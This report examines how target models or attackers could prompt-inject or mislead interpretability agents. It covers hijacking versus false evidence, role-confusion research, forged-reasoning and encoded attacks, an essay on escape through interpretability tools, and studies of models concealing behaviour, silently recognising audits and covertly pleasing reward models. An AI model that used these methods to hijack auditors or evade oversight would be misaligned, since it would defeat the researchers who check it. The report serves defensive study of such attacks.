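# Prompt injection and manipulation of interpretability agents by the models they study

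## What interpretability agents do and what prompt injection is

An interpretability agent is a language model with software tools that investigates another AI model, called the target model, and reports what it finds. Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what goes on inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes agents that choose and run interpretability methods on their own to explain a model, audit it for deception or intervene on it. These agents are appealing mainly because they could save labour. A careful study of one small part of a network can occupy several researchers for a long time, and a network has many parts.

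Language models in general are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes it follow instructions that its operator, the person or company that set it to work, never gave. This matters for interpretability agents because much of what they read comes from the target model. If the target model, or someone who shaped its training, could put instructions or misleading evidence in that material, the agent's report might serve them instead of the researcher who asked for it. Few experiments have tested this directly. Most of the evidence comes from related systems, such as assistants that browse the web and models that grade other models' answers, so applying it to interpretability agents requires inference.

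### The agent loop

The language model at the centre of an agent, called its backbone, has access to the target model only through tools. To use a tool, the backbone writes a request that names the tool and its inputs. A surrounding program runs the tool and adds the output to the backbone's context, the text that contains the assignment, the backbone's earlier writing and the earlier tool results. The backbone then reads the context and writes the next step, and this cycle repeats until it writes a report.

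Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a compact agent of this kind in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and gave the agent the task of finding the behaviour. Its backbone is Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The task is in the system prompt, the instructions that an operator puts at the start of the context. The backbone then repeatedly chooses what to try, calls a tool and reads the result. The surrounding program prompts it to continue until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), excluding tool output. It must then narrow its findings to ten predictions, and a separate language model judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour.

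Other agents follow a stricter routine. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, used Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what individual components of a network do in a given task. In each round, the backbone analyses the last results, proposes three to five hypotheses to explain them, and suggests the next experiments with a reason for each. The run ends when it gives a final hypothesis and calls no more tools. On average, this took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Each call added text to the backbone's context, and the results of early calls could influence later hypotheses.

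### The main tools

The simplest tool is conversation. The AuditBench agent can write a system prompt for the target model and exchange messages with it over many turns. An additional tool, prefilling, lets the agent choose the words that begin the target's reply. Some agents use only behavioural tests like these, and in AuditBench the agent did best with tools that generate many varied prompts, rather than tools that look inside the model.

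Inward-looking tools work on activations, the vectors of numbers that a language model computes at every layer and token position as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many of them respond to a recognisable kind of input, such as text in Portuguese. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents a dictionary of 131,072 features for a single layer. Nobody can inspect that many by hand, so a language model usually writes a short label for each feature, and an agent may read the labels.

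An activation verbaliser turns an activation directly into text, without a dictionary. One type is the activation oracle, which *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) defines as a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about activation vectors. For the AuditBench agent, Sheshadri and colleagues took activations from 50 generic prompts, queried an oracle five times at each token position, and gave the agent the resulting descriptions rather than the vectors.

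In an intervention, the agent changes an activation and observes the effect. Steering adds a chosen vector to the target model's activations while it is writing, and the AuditBench steering tool returns both the normal reply and the steered one. The agent of Haklay and colleagues used activation patching, in which the tool replaces one component's output with its value on a different input and measures how the model's answer changes. Interventions are the closest thing the agent has to a controlled experiment, since they test whether a component affects the output and not merely whether it is active at the same time.

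A readout is any text or number that such a tool returns about the target model's internals. Readouts differ in how much language they can contain. A verbaliser returns whole sentences, whereas the probe in SAEScientist-Bench returns activation strengths and ranks.

### From neuron explanations to auditing agents

The work that led to these agents began with a procedure that researchers had fixed entirely beforehand, so the model did not choose which experiment came next. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain single neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 read text on which a neuron was strongly active and proposed what the neuron responds to, and a scoring step then tested the proposal on other text. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, released an explanation and a score for every neuron in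 GPT-2.

That changed with MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, which Rott Shaham and colleagues presented in 2024. According to Haklay and colleagues, earlier systems automated the analysis of experiments that people had chosen, while MAIA designed its own experiments and used the results to refine its hypotheses.

In 2025 Anthropic announced three agents for alignment audits, which are systematic searches for traits such as sycophancy or hidden goals in a model. The first carried out open-ended investigations using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The second wrote and ran tests for a behaviour specified by a researcher, and the third, a red-teaming agent, held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. Anthropic wanted to save researchers' time and make audits repeatable. A human auditor who has solved a test case cannot attempt it afresh, but any number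 of agents can start from the same state. Anthropic used the agents on its own Claude 4 models as well as on test cases.

By 2026 Anthropic was using automated auditing as part of its checks on models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri, an agent that probes a model through conversation, with the settings of a production audit. It generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, and a human researcher worked from its reports and transcripts. Petri as they ran it tests only behaviour. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 lists activation oracles and sparse-autoencoder features among the methods tried in the alignment assessment, but this doesn't establish that an agent operated them. Routine use is therefore better documented publicly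 for agents that question a model than for agents that read its internals, although researchers have built several agents that read internals this year.

### Why the backbone is a general-purpose model

All of these jobs require a range of skills. In SAEScientist-Bench, an agent receives a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and must find the feature that best represents it. A good attempt involves writing Portuguese sentences, writing English sentences about Portuguese as a control, comparing the activations, and noticing when a candidate feature responds to the topic instead of the language. Tan and colleagues gave the task to ten agents built on general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ran them in Codex and Cursor, two ordinary programming environments. Among the models they could match to a general index of model capability, scores on the task had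 a rank correlation of 0.80 with that index. The sample is small and the correlation doesn't establish cause, but it is consistent with the practice of building agents on whichever strong general model is available.

A general agent is also easy to switch to a new task. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) presents HARP, an agent built on GPT-4o mini that answers questions about an activation by looking up similar activations in a database and doing simple arithmetic on them. The user can change HARP's task without changing the code or the weights, by attaching a different "skill", a short description in English of what to look for and what to return. For example, a skill can have the agent list the main concepts in an activation or try to draw out information that a fine-tuned model is hiding.

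A backbone that can take on any of these tasks from a written description can also take on tasks unrelated to interpretability, such as composing a poem or, given the right tool, deleting a file. A sparse autoencoder could do neither, whatever text passed through it. An attacker would rely on the same breadth that makes the backbone useful, and it is an open question how readily the backbone acts on a description that did not come from its operator. What it can then do depends on its tools. An agent in a programming environment may be able to run commands, while one that can only query a feature dictionary can damage little except its own findings. Tan and colleagues disabled outside network access to keep their benchmark clean, which would also limit what a misdirected agent could reach.

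### Direct, indirect and second-order injection

In direct prompt injection, the user supplies the unauthorised instruction. Suppose the operator of a cooking site restricts its assistant to recipes. A visitor tells the assistant to write limericks instead, and it does.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that someone else asks a model to process. For example, a reader asks an assistant to summarise a web page about baking bread. The page's writer has included an instruction for any language model reading it to answer in rhyme, and the assistant writes the summary in rhyme. The reader didn't want this and may never have noticed the instruction. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*, and pointed out that the attacker needs no access to the assistant, only a place to leave text where the assistant is likely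 to retrieve it.

A second-order injection acts on one model through another model's output. If the summary of the bread page includes the line about rhyming and a second model translates the summary, the translation may rhyme too, even though the second model never saw the page.

Direct injection is rarely a concern for an interpretability agent, because its operator is the researcher who writes the assignment and is entitled to give it orders. Indirect injection is a greater concern, because the target model's replies reach the agent as tool results, much as a web page reaches a browsing assistant. Second-order injection is also possible when another model sits between the target and the agent, such as a language model that writes the feature labels. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that coordinates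 one component that finds features and another that explains them. By default, the explaining component uses the same language model as the agent. Text that swayed the model in one role might well sway it in the other, though this is a guess from the design, not an experimental result.

Injection is defined by its effect on the agent, regardless of anyone's intention. Someone who fine-tunes the target model or plants documents in its training data could write the instruction. The target model might also reproduce instruction-like text from its training without any purpose, and the agent might still obey it.

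### Hijacking and false evidence

Material from the target model can spoil an investigation in two ways. It can hijack the agent, making it pursue a task other than the one its operator assigned. It can also give the agent false evidence, so that the agent does its assigned task but reaches a wrong conclusion.

One of Anthropic's published examples can illustrate the difference between hijacking an agent and giving it false evidence. The investigator agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that its target model recommended bottled water too often, and then tested it. If a reply from the target had hijacked the agent at that point, it might have abandoned the test and spent its remaining steps writing an essay about rivers. If the target's replies had been false evidence instead, the agent would have run the test, read several replies praising tap water, and reported that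 the hypothesis had failed, leaving a log that looked like careful work.

A model can give an agent false evidence without injecting an instruction. The target models in AuditBench come close to showing this. Many of them confessed their hidden behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model rewrite the confessions to remove the revealing content, then trained the targets on the rewritten versions. The new replies withheld what the agent was looking for but did not try to redirect it, and the more effective form of this training made the models harder to audit. An injected instruction to record a clean result is harder to classify, because the agent produces the expected kind of report, but with a false finding. It is still hijacking, because the agent followed the instruction instead of weighing the evidence.

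An experimenter can demonstrate hijacking from the agent's logs alone, by showing that the agent takes an action its assignment gave no reason for, and does not take it when the same material arrives without the injected instruction. Showing that false evidence misled the agent, however, requires knowing the truth about the target model, because a wrong finding can only be recognised against a known answer. Researchers therefore plant behaviours in test models, although Anthropic acknowledges that these may not resemble the behaviours of real models.

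*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) describes another control, in which an auditing model receives a passage of policy text with a package of readouts that belongs to a different passage. The package has the normal format and contains no instructions. The control tests whether the auditor checks that the evidence is relevant or cites it because it looks like typical audit evidence. Barez and colleagues recommend a more hostile test, in which auditors construct features whose activation patterns are meant to lead an automated pipeline to a wrong explanation, then check whether the pipeline produces that explanation.

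Hijacking and false descriptions require different defences. Removing dangerous tools limits what a hijacked agent can do, and stripping instructions out of tool results may prevent the hijacking, but neither measure protects against a fluent, false description of a feature. An investigation needs a second source of evidence for that. Barez and colleagues suggest generating explanations again with a different explaining model and testing some of them by activation patching. Such cross-checks are of little use against hijacking when the hijacked agent has to run them.

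## How content from the target model reaches the agent

An agent reads both text written by the target model and numbers computed from that model's activations. The two create different opportunities for hijacking and false evidence. A hypothetical audit can show where each piece of text comes from.

A museum runs a chatbot for visitors. The chatbot's developer fine-tuned it on the museum's internal documents, one of which records that a famous harbour scene on display is a copy because the original is away for restoration. A researcher asks an interpretability agent whether the chatbot, which is the target model, conceals anything it knows about the collection. The agent can talk to the chatbot, look up its most active features and query an activation verbaliser. At the start, the agent's context holds only the researcher's assignment and the tool descriptions, so none of it comes from the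 target.

### The interview

The agent first asks whether the harbour scene is the original. The target answers that it is, adds a date and recommends the museum café. The whole reply, including the recommendation, enters the agent's context without being checked or rephrased.

The basic chat tool in AuditBench returns one reply at a time, but Sheshadri and colleagues also built tools that send the target up to 100 prompts in one call and return all the replies, each up to 128 tokens long. One such call can give the agent up to 12,800 tokens of the target's writing, about half of what the agent writes in a whole run.

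The target's output can include text that someone else wrote. If the museum lets the chatbot read visitor reviews, a reply may repeat a sentence from one of them, and the agent can't tell from the reply alone that a visitor wrote it.

### The feature lookup

Next, the agent asks which features were most active while the target processed the question about the painting. The tool returns a list of features, each with an activation strength and a label, so the agent's context now contains phrases that the target never wrote. One of the strongest features is labeled "reproductions of artworks".

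In AuditBench, the labels came from a published dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the model that Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned to make their targets. The planted behaviours could affect which labels appeared but could not add or reword any. Claude Haiku 4.5 then discarded features about syntax and other generic matters and, in a second pass, positions where the features shared no theme. It returned only identification numbers and scores, so it added no words of its own.

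An agent that doubts a feature's label can read the passages on which the feature was active. *Automating interpretability with agents 2*, a post about an agent that writes feature explanations, describes a system that collected activations over 30 million tokens of existing text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the features. In a system like this, the wording of the example passages comes from whoever wrote the existing text. If a tool instead took its examples from the target's own conversations, the target would choose their wording.

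### The verbaliser

With this lead, the agent selects the activation at the end of its question and passes it to the verbaliser, which returns a paragraph about a painting's authenticity and a replacement hung during its restoration. None of this came up in the interview.

The verbaliser chose these words, but it could have drawn on several sources. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start their verbaliser as a copy of the target model, train it on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then reward it when a second model can rebuild the activation from its description. The descriptions sometimes quote the target's input word for word, and sometimes invent details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses results in which the explanations drew on the verbaliser's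 own processing instead of the target's. The reward also puts fairly weak constraints on the wording. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that, for one released verbaliser, reconstruction depended on as few as 2% of the specific claims in the explanations.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a deliberately misaligned model, they started the verbaliser from that model itself, as they would for a production model. This helped because the copy already contained some of the information the target was hiding. It also means whatever someone trains into a target may be present in its verbaliser before the verbaliser receives any activations.

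*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a real experiment close to the museum audit. It used twelve models, each fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", and applied verbalisers that had been trained on the original models and were not retrained. The secret word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of token positions. An agent that queried one position would usually miss the secret, so it has reason to query many, and each query puts up to about 500 tokens of generated prose into its context.

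### The report

The museum agent concludes that the chatbot knows the painting is a copy and tells visitors otherwise. To write this up, it rereads its notes, which include passages copied from what it read earlier. The AuditBench agent has instructions to keep a research log and to write a file on each suspected behaviour, with verbatim quotes from the target as evidence. At the end it reviews these files and deletes all but the ten most promising. So a sentence from the first interview can re-enter the context, in a file the agent wrote, while the agent is deciding which findings to delete.

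Other models may also read an agent's findings. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single investigator solved one test audit 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings in an outer loop raised this to 42%. The improvement depends on passing on what individual agents found, which could include a hostile sentence.

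The table compares the routes. Its model count includes the target and any other language models that handled the material before the agent read it.

| Route | Who chose the words | How freely the target model could shape them | Models they passed through | Stored for later agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | The target model, which may repeat text from its input | Almost without limit, apart from length caps and any opening words the agent imposes | One: the target | Only if the agent saves transcripts or quotes them in its findings |
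| Feature labels and example texts | A labelling model chose the labels; the writers of the text collection chose the examples | With a ready-made dictionary, it affects only which entries appear; it has more influence if its own outputs supply the examples | Labels: one, the labeller. Examples: usually none | Yes, as part of a dictionary that many audits can share |
| Verbaliser output | The verbaliser, which may quote the target's input | Indirectly, through its activations; also through shared weights if the verbaliser began as a copy | Two: the target and the verbaliser | Usually not, unless the agent copies it into its findings |
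| Numeric scores | Nobody; a program computes them | It can push a value up or down but cannot add a word | One: the target, whose activations supply the numbers | Often, in tables of results |

A higher count does not make the text safer, since a labeller or verbaliser can pass on a phrase it has read. Storage affects how many audits hostile text can reach. A hostile reply affects only the audit in which the target gives it, unless someone saves it, whereas a hostile label could reach every agent that looks up the same feature. Measured evidence is strongest for replies and much thinner for labels and activations.

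### Who could be behind hostile content

An outsider can use the target model to pass manipulative text to the agent. In *Exploring the Robustness of Model-Graded Evaluations and Automated Interpretability*, Lermen and Kvapil (2023) appended text to the questions they gave a tested model. The model copied this text into its answers, where it misled the model grading them. An attacker must be able to write to the tested model's input, and in this experiment the text also relied on knowledge of the grader's prompt.

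In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) study attacks on agents that carry out long tasks. They assume an outside attacker with less exact knowledge, who can guess the task, the likely tools and the main steps, and can rehearse on a similar agent, but cannot change the text once the real run starts. In one attack, a refund record contained a false note that an earlier refund had never arrived. The agent checked the order, the amount and the payee against genuine records, then paid a further $3,612.59. The attack worked by giving the agent a plausible reason to act, which suggests that an interpretability agent could not protect itself just by watching for text that reads like a command.

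The outsider would have fewer opportunities in the museum audit, because the agent writes the prompts. A hostile review matters only if the chatbot retrieves it during the interview or learned it in training. Manipulating the agent through activations would be far harder, because the outsider would need influence over the target's training and some knowledge of how the feature dictionary or the verbaliser converts the resulting activations into descriptions.

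Training can also produce hostile content without anyone intending it. Suppose a language model grades the target's answers during training, and a certain phrase happens to raise the grades. With enough repetitions, training will make that phrase more common, even if the target has no understanding of graders. The phrase would matter in an audit if the agent's backbone had the same weakness as the grader, which seems more likely when the two come from the same model family.

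The misaligned model that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited is a planted example of something similar. Researchers had trained this version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit 47 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. One bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. This shows that a model can learn to please a scoring model covertly, but not that ordinary training produces this behaviour. In a second case, without planted behaviour, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a prompt that described a reward for even numbers, and it answered a request for a random odd number with 42. That result changed with small details of the prompt.

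Manipulating the agent is harder for a target model acting on its own goals. The model would need a goal that the audit threatens, and it would have to recognise the audit, suspect that a language model is reading its replies, and predict what would sway that reader. Models may already be able to recognise audits. Using their verbaliser, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the suspicion. They treat the measure as a way to compare conditions, not as an estimate of what the model believes.

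A target that recognised an audit could influence the agent through its replies simply by writing them. To do so through a verbaliser, it would also have to control its own activations and know how the tool translates them. Lermen and Kvapil worried about future models adding injections "out of their own volition", but in their experiments people wrote the injections. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some targets to embed encoded messages about AI welfare in their output only when they believe they are generating synthetic data. This behaviour is also artificial, but it shows that a model can aim hidden text at a particular kind of use.

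Instructions may also reach the agent without anyone intending it. Large text collections contain many kinds of instructions, including prompts for chatbots and discussions of how to get around their rules. A feature that responds to such material will have it among its examples, and an accurate label may mention it. The first AuditBench filter is explicitly instructed to drop features about jailbreaking (getting a model to break its rules) and about instructions in general. Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to remove uninformative features, but this step would also keep some instruction-like text away from the agent.

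Producing text of this kind takes no knowledge or ability, but because nobody has tuned it to affect the agent, any single passage is unlikely to affect it much. Harmless material can still change the course of an investigation. When the AuditBench agent read summaries of earlier conversations with its target, it probed the target about a third as often as it did without them. In half of those runs, it used its probes to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise.

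### Interpretability tools as an attack channel

The essay *Interpretability Tools Are an Attack Channel*, which other posts were citing by August 2022, argues that any attempt to read a sufficiently capable model's internals gives that model a way to escape. It assumes that the model in training is a misaligned superintelligence that knows researchers are studying it. It also assumes that the interpretability tool is too complex for anyone to prove free of flaws, that the model controls the complicated input the tool processes, and that a sufficiently intelligent model can find and exploit any flaw that exists. On these assumptions, the model could think in a pattern that turns into malware when the tool reads it.

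In the essay's first scenario, people study the tool's output, and the model takes over the computer that runs the tool and escapes, perhaps by manipulating those people. In the second, the tool feeds back into training automatically, so the model could use it to rewrite its own parameters. As a precedent, the essay cites the fact that people can synthesise DNA that infects the computer sequencing it. It concludes that developers must align a model before it becomes superintelligent.

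Several replies challenged the first premise. One pointed out that the argument assumes an actual superintelligence, not a dangerous successor to current systems. The essay's author agreed, but said a model might pass the threshold suddenly and unnoticed. Another reply argued that much less capable systems could already be catastrophic, and that humans, who are roughly as capable as those systems, are nowhere near able to carry out the attack. This seems right for malware hidden in activations, because a model would have to learn how a tool reads its activations, perhaps without ever seeing the tool, whereas people who attack a DNA sequencer can study it from outside.

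An attack on an interpretability agent requires a much weaker version of that premise. The essay's attack has to find a flaw in software, while a hostile reply only has to persuade a language model that routinely reads text and acts on it. Lermen and Kvapil managed this with models from 2023. The consequences may also be smaller than in the essay, since they depend on the agent's tools.

A different reply disputed the second premise, arguing that engineers can build a narrow, well-defined interface with no security flaws much more easily than they can secure the model itself. For example, a system could cut the power whenever a tool detects a particular plan. The commenter made an exception for people, whom a model might still trick into breaking the security. The same exception applies to an interpretability agent, because it takes over the researcher's job of reading open-ended output and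 deciding what to do next. Numeric scores are much closer to the narrow interface the commenter had in mind.

The essay accepts that an automatic shut-off would be "pretty secure", but argues that a superintelligence would break the detector so that it never fired. In this report's terms, that objection is about false evidence rather than hijacking. A narrow channel can stop the target from giving the agent orders, but the number that comes through it may still be wrong.

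One commenter suggested weighing each tool's scientific benefit against the risk it creates. *The defender's advantage of interpretability* says a tool does more harm than good when it conveys information inefficiently, the target is highly capable, and the security around the target is weak. The evidence on whether activation verbalisers convey information efficiently is mixed. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles have so far given interpretability agents no clear gain. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with their verbaliser could trace the cause of a model's misalignment without seeing its training data, which agents could not reliably do with the tools the team had tried before. The risk is therefore easier to justify for some verbalisers than for others.

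Work on auditing agents often has to assume that the auditor is sound. Liu and colleagues built an auditor that reads the record of a working agent's run and decides whether each consequential action may go ahead. Running on Claude Sonnet 5, it blocked 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of the others. They treat the auditor as trusted, although it reads text that the attacker wrote, and place attacks on it outside their threat model. Their program confirms that any passage the auditor cites exists, but a language model still judges what the passage means. They acknowledge that text aimed at the auditor could make it pass a harmful action or block a harmless one, and that they measured neither failure. Their figures therefore cover only attacks on the working agent. In an interpretability audit, the auditor is the agent that reads the hostile text, so the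 same assumption would exclude the attacks this report is about.

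## Why a language model follows instructions in text it was only asked to read

A language model receives its instructions and the text it is asked to read as a single sequence of tokens. For an interpretability agent, that sequence contains everything in its context, from the system prompt to the latest tool result. In the museum audit, the chatbot's reply about the harbour scene would come shortly after the assignment in that sequence, and the backbone would process both with the same mechanisms.

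### How a model tells one speaker from another

Role markers divide the sequence into parts. One marker opens the user's turn, another opens a tool result, and so on. The markers are tokens too, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) points out that model families use entirely different markers for the same role.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trace role markers back to a formatting trick. An early language model given a sum might continue with another sum instead of solving it, so people labelled the question and the start of the answer to show that a reply should come next. Developers later replaced these labels with special tokens that their own software inserts. They also gave the roles different levels of authority. System text should outrank user text, and the model should treat a tool result as information rather than as a command.

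Nothing in an ordinary language model's architecture enforces that ranking. An operating system can refuse a command from an account that lacks permission, but a token in a tool result can affect the model's next word just as a token in the system prompt can. The model has to learn the difference in authority from training examples, and it may instead learn a different rule that also fits them.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model could identify who is speaking. It could use structure, meaning the marker tokens around a message, or content, assuming that a short instruction probably comes from the user and a block of structured data probably comes from a tool. Using content would work equally well with all the markers removed, so anyone able to imitate a speaker's content could pass as that speaker. Fake content generally fools models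 when it comes with fake structure.

### Prompt injection as role confusion

Ye and colleagues measured which of these cues a model relies on. They wrapped passages of web text in the markers for each of five roles: system, user, tool, assistant, and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one activation and gives a probability for each role. The passages were identical across roles, so the probe could learn only how the markers affect the activations. They call the probability for the user role "Userness" and name the others the same way.

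They next took 200 real conversations and wrapped each one entirely in tool markers, which is roughly how a user-style command in a web page looks to a model. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% for the user's messages on four open models, though it should have fallen to almost nothing if the markers determined the perceived role. Toolness never reached 20%. Position also overrode the markers. In one model, gpt-oss-20b, the system prompt had a Systemness of about 5% when the researchers moved it to the hundredth token of a scrambled conversation, while unmarked text at the very beginning came close to 100%.

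Text in the style of an assistant was even harder to relabel, with Assistantness of 85% to 98% inside tool markers. A target model's replies are also written in this style, so an interpretability agent's backbone might represent them partly as its own earlier answers, even though they arrive as tool results. Each model in the experiment was reading answers it had generated itself, so this inference is strongest when the target and the backbone are closely related.

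To test whether this confusion predicts successful attacks, the researchers placed a fixed command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied only the framing of the command, using 212 templates, some of which explicitly claimed that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success after they controlled for the role the template claimed. In their regression, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

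A second experiment comes closer to showing cause. The researchers added forged reasoning, in the style of a model's own chain of thought, to harmful requests. The forgeries worked about as well when they gave absurd reasons for complying as when they gave plausible ones. But when another model rewrote them in ordinary prose and kept the argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the probability the probe assigned to the chain-of-thought role fell from 79% to 29%. The text's style, rather than its argument, apparently led the models to treat it as authoritative.

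These results support the role-confusion account but don't prove it. A template that raises Userness might also make a command more persuasive for other reasons, and the probe reads activations without changing them. All 1,000 attempts were on gpt-oss-20b, which had followed ordinary injections in 26% of earlier tests, while the other models tested followed them in at most 2%. The probe measurements cover models of about 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the models behind current interpretability agents may be much larger.

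### Where an instruction becomes readable and where it changes behaviour

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning the model's activations. Two other studies suggest this claim is too strong, because models carry information about where an instruction came from, or at least about whether they should follow it.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, ran eight open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the emails, files and messages that an agent reads contain unauthorised side-tasks. They trained a linear probe to detect, just before the model wrote its next step, whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On attacks, task settings and system prompts all absent from its training, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979. AUROC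 is the chance that the probe ranks a random injected case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal was as clear in the largest model, which had 2.8 trillion parameters, as in the small ones.

The models could still obey an injection that the probe had detected. Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps with a detected injection and found two common kinds of failure: the model never mentioned the risk in its written reasoning, or it recognised the risk there and went ahead anyway. In two models, the signal was already present before the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant, so those stages failed to teach the models how to act on it. For two of the eight models, the description that best matched the probe's signal was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. It seems likely, then, that a backbone can represent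 a command both as something found in a tool result and as something the user might have said, and that it often acts on the second representation.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers at which such information begins to affect behaviour. They wrote 1,440 prompts in which the same command was either a request to carry out or part of a note to summarise, with or without quotation marks. In the strictest test, they reversed the link between quotation marks and the command's role between training and evaluation. A probe still distinguished requests from notes with an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier that saw only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508.

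A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Yu and colleagues also intervened. They defined a role direction as the difference between the average activation for requests and the average activation for notes, scaled to length one. They then took 100 pairs of new prompts, one asking about the weather and the other asking for a calculation, to which the model had to reply with the name of a tool. At the last token before the reply, they replaced the calculation prompt's activation h with

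h′ = h + P(h_D − h),

where h_D is the activation from the weather prompt and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the role direction. Everything else in h stayed the same.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this swap changed none of the tool choices at layers 8, 12 and 16. It changed 82% of them at layer 18, 96% at layer 20 and 98% at layer 22. Swapping everything except the role direction changed at most 7%. On an easier set of prompts, a probe could identify the role with perfect accuracy by layer 4, well before the layers where the swap had any effect. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar jump between layers 14 and 16 of its 32, though in that test the researchers swapped the whole activation.

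The swap does not show that changing the perceived role alone would change the action, because both prompts in each pair were genuine requests that differed in the tool they needed, not in their role. The role direction therefore probably carries some information about the choice of tool at these layers. On real attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, correcting activations along the role direction lowered the attack success rate only from 34.6% to 33.8%. Correcting along a direction computed from the difference between hijacked and resisted runs lowered it to 21.2%.

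Injected text stays in the context, where the model can process it again at every step of a long audit. In the same study, correcting a single token at layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B left 25% of attacks successful in one-step runs but 84% in runs of three or more steps. Applying a correction across the whole tool output held the overall success rate to 32%. Corrections also transferred poorly between sources. A correction that Yu and colleagues learned from tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but did little against attacks through stored memory. An interpretability agent reads replies, labels, decoded activations and its own notes, so a fix that works for one of these sources might fail for another.

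### Nine ways in which injections differ

Whether a sentence is an injection depends partly on the user's task. The steps in a document are legitimate instructions if the user asked the agent to carry them out, but not if the user asked only for a summary. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies each injection together with the user's task and the system it enters. It uses nine dimensions with two categories each, and includes only dimensions that affect which defences work. The last column of the table applies these dimensions to the museum audit with hypothetical examples.

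| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Example in the museum audit |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Whether the system treats the source as trusted | The chatbot's replies are untrusted, but the agent's saved notes may count as trusted |
| Fragmentation | One input or several that work together | Half of an instruction is in a reply and half in a feature's example text |
| Presentation visibility | Whether the user's view shows the text | A log viewer leaves out part of a tool result |
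| Instruction interpretability | Whether a reviewer can understand it without decoding | A reply contains an encoded string |
| Conditionality | Whether it applies only under a stated condition | It applies only if the agent asks about the harbour scene |
| Agent state modification | Whether it seeks a lasting change to what the agent stores | It asks for a new rule in the agent's notes |
| Topic relation | Whether it concerns the subject of the task | It concerns the painting, not an unrelated poem |
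| Intended effect | Whether it changes the agent's actions or only their content | The agent runs the same tests but reports a different result |
| Original-task completion | Whether the assigned task still gets done | The agent finishes the audit and also runs an extra command |

Instruction interpretability matters because a backbone may understand languages and encodings that a human reviewer or automatic filter does not. Chang and colleagues describe a real case in which Claude rejected a destructive command in a document of setup instructions but carried it out when it was encoded. An interpretability agent may be especially exposed because it ought to decode unexplained strings in a target's replies. Some of the AuditBench targets had learned to hide encoded messages in their output, and an agent that never decoded anything would miss them.

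Encoding can also make an attack less effective. In tests by Yu and colleagues on Qwen-2.5-7B, encoded attacks succeeded 45% of the time without any correction, compared with 85% for plain ones. But the correction that cut the success rate of plain attacks to 8.5% cut that of encoded attacks only to 39%. With stronger backbones, fewer encoded attacks would probably fail because of decoding errors, which would help the attacker further.

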